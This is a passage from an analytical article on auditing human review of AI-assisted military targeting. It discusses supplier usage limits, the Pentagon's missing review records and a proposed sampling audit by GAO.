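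The penalty could also keep information from the Pentagon. A supplier that has watched Anthropic lose this business will hesitate to report that its own model performs badly in cities. Even a company that accepts "any lawful use" should be able to warn officers about a fault without risking its other contracts.

The veto was always a narrow check on human review, though. Anthropic's limit concerned weapons that attack without a person's decision. It didn't forbid Claude from helping to rank a thousand targets for officers to approve, and the company could have fully enforced its terms without anyone rechecking the school in Minab. A supplier may also be unable to see how officers use its model on a classified network. Microsoft acted on press reports when it cut off services to an Israeli military unit.

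Palantir probably sees more, because it had staff at Centcom's headquarters and its software handles the approvals. But it would not be an independent auditor, because it works for the command it would be checking and would be reviewing its own product.

### The missing records

An outside checker would need a command's internal records to tell a careful review from a quick click, and very few of those records are public.

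| Record | What a checker could learn | What is public for US forces |
|---|---|---|
| Review time for each target | Whether officers had time to read the evidence | No figures |
| Rejections, with reasons | Whether reviewers ever refuse, and what persuades them | No figures |
| Error rates | How many wrong targets the software proposes and people approve | Some test results for older software and a few known cases such as Minab, but no rate for a campaign |
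| System logs | What each reviewer saw, opened and ignored | None, including for Minab |
| List of AI systems in use | Which programs to examine | A total of 378 projects, but no full list |
| Autonomous weapons approved | Whether the senior review happens | No list; the required reports go to Congress |

Even a list of AI systems is harder to get from the Pentagon than from other departments. Federal agencies must inventory their AI uses, but the Department of Defense is exempt, as GAO noted in a review of generative AI.

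There are good reasons to keep some of these records secret, since an enemy who read why targets were rejected might learn to disguise a missile store as a clinic. But it is hard to see how an enemy would benefit from learning, a year after a campaign, whether officers spent a median of four minutes or 40 on each building. The Pentagon could release such figures without naming any targets.

GAO auditors with security clearances could check the totals. Suppose they drew 400 approved buildings at random from a campaign and read the log for each. If officers had approved 40 of them in under a minute, the auditors could estimate the share for the whole campaign at 10 percent, give or take about three points. Some logged review times would be too long, since an officer may open a file and then do something else. The auditors should therefore give the evidence for some of the 400 buildings to other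 reviewers who don't know what the officers decided.

Congress could ask for this without passing a new law. The October audit began with a provision in a Senate committee report. The audit took from September 2024 to October 2026, about 25 times the 30 days in which Hegseth wants new models available. If a study took that long, the command would probably have replaced the software before auditors finished. A small sample every few months would be less thorough, but commanders would get the results while the same officers were still using the same program.
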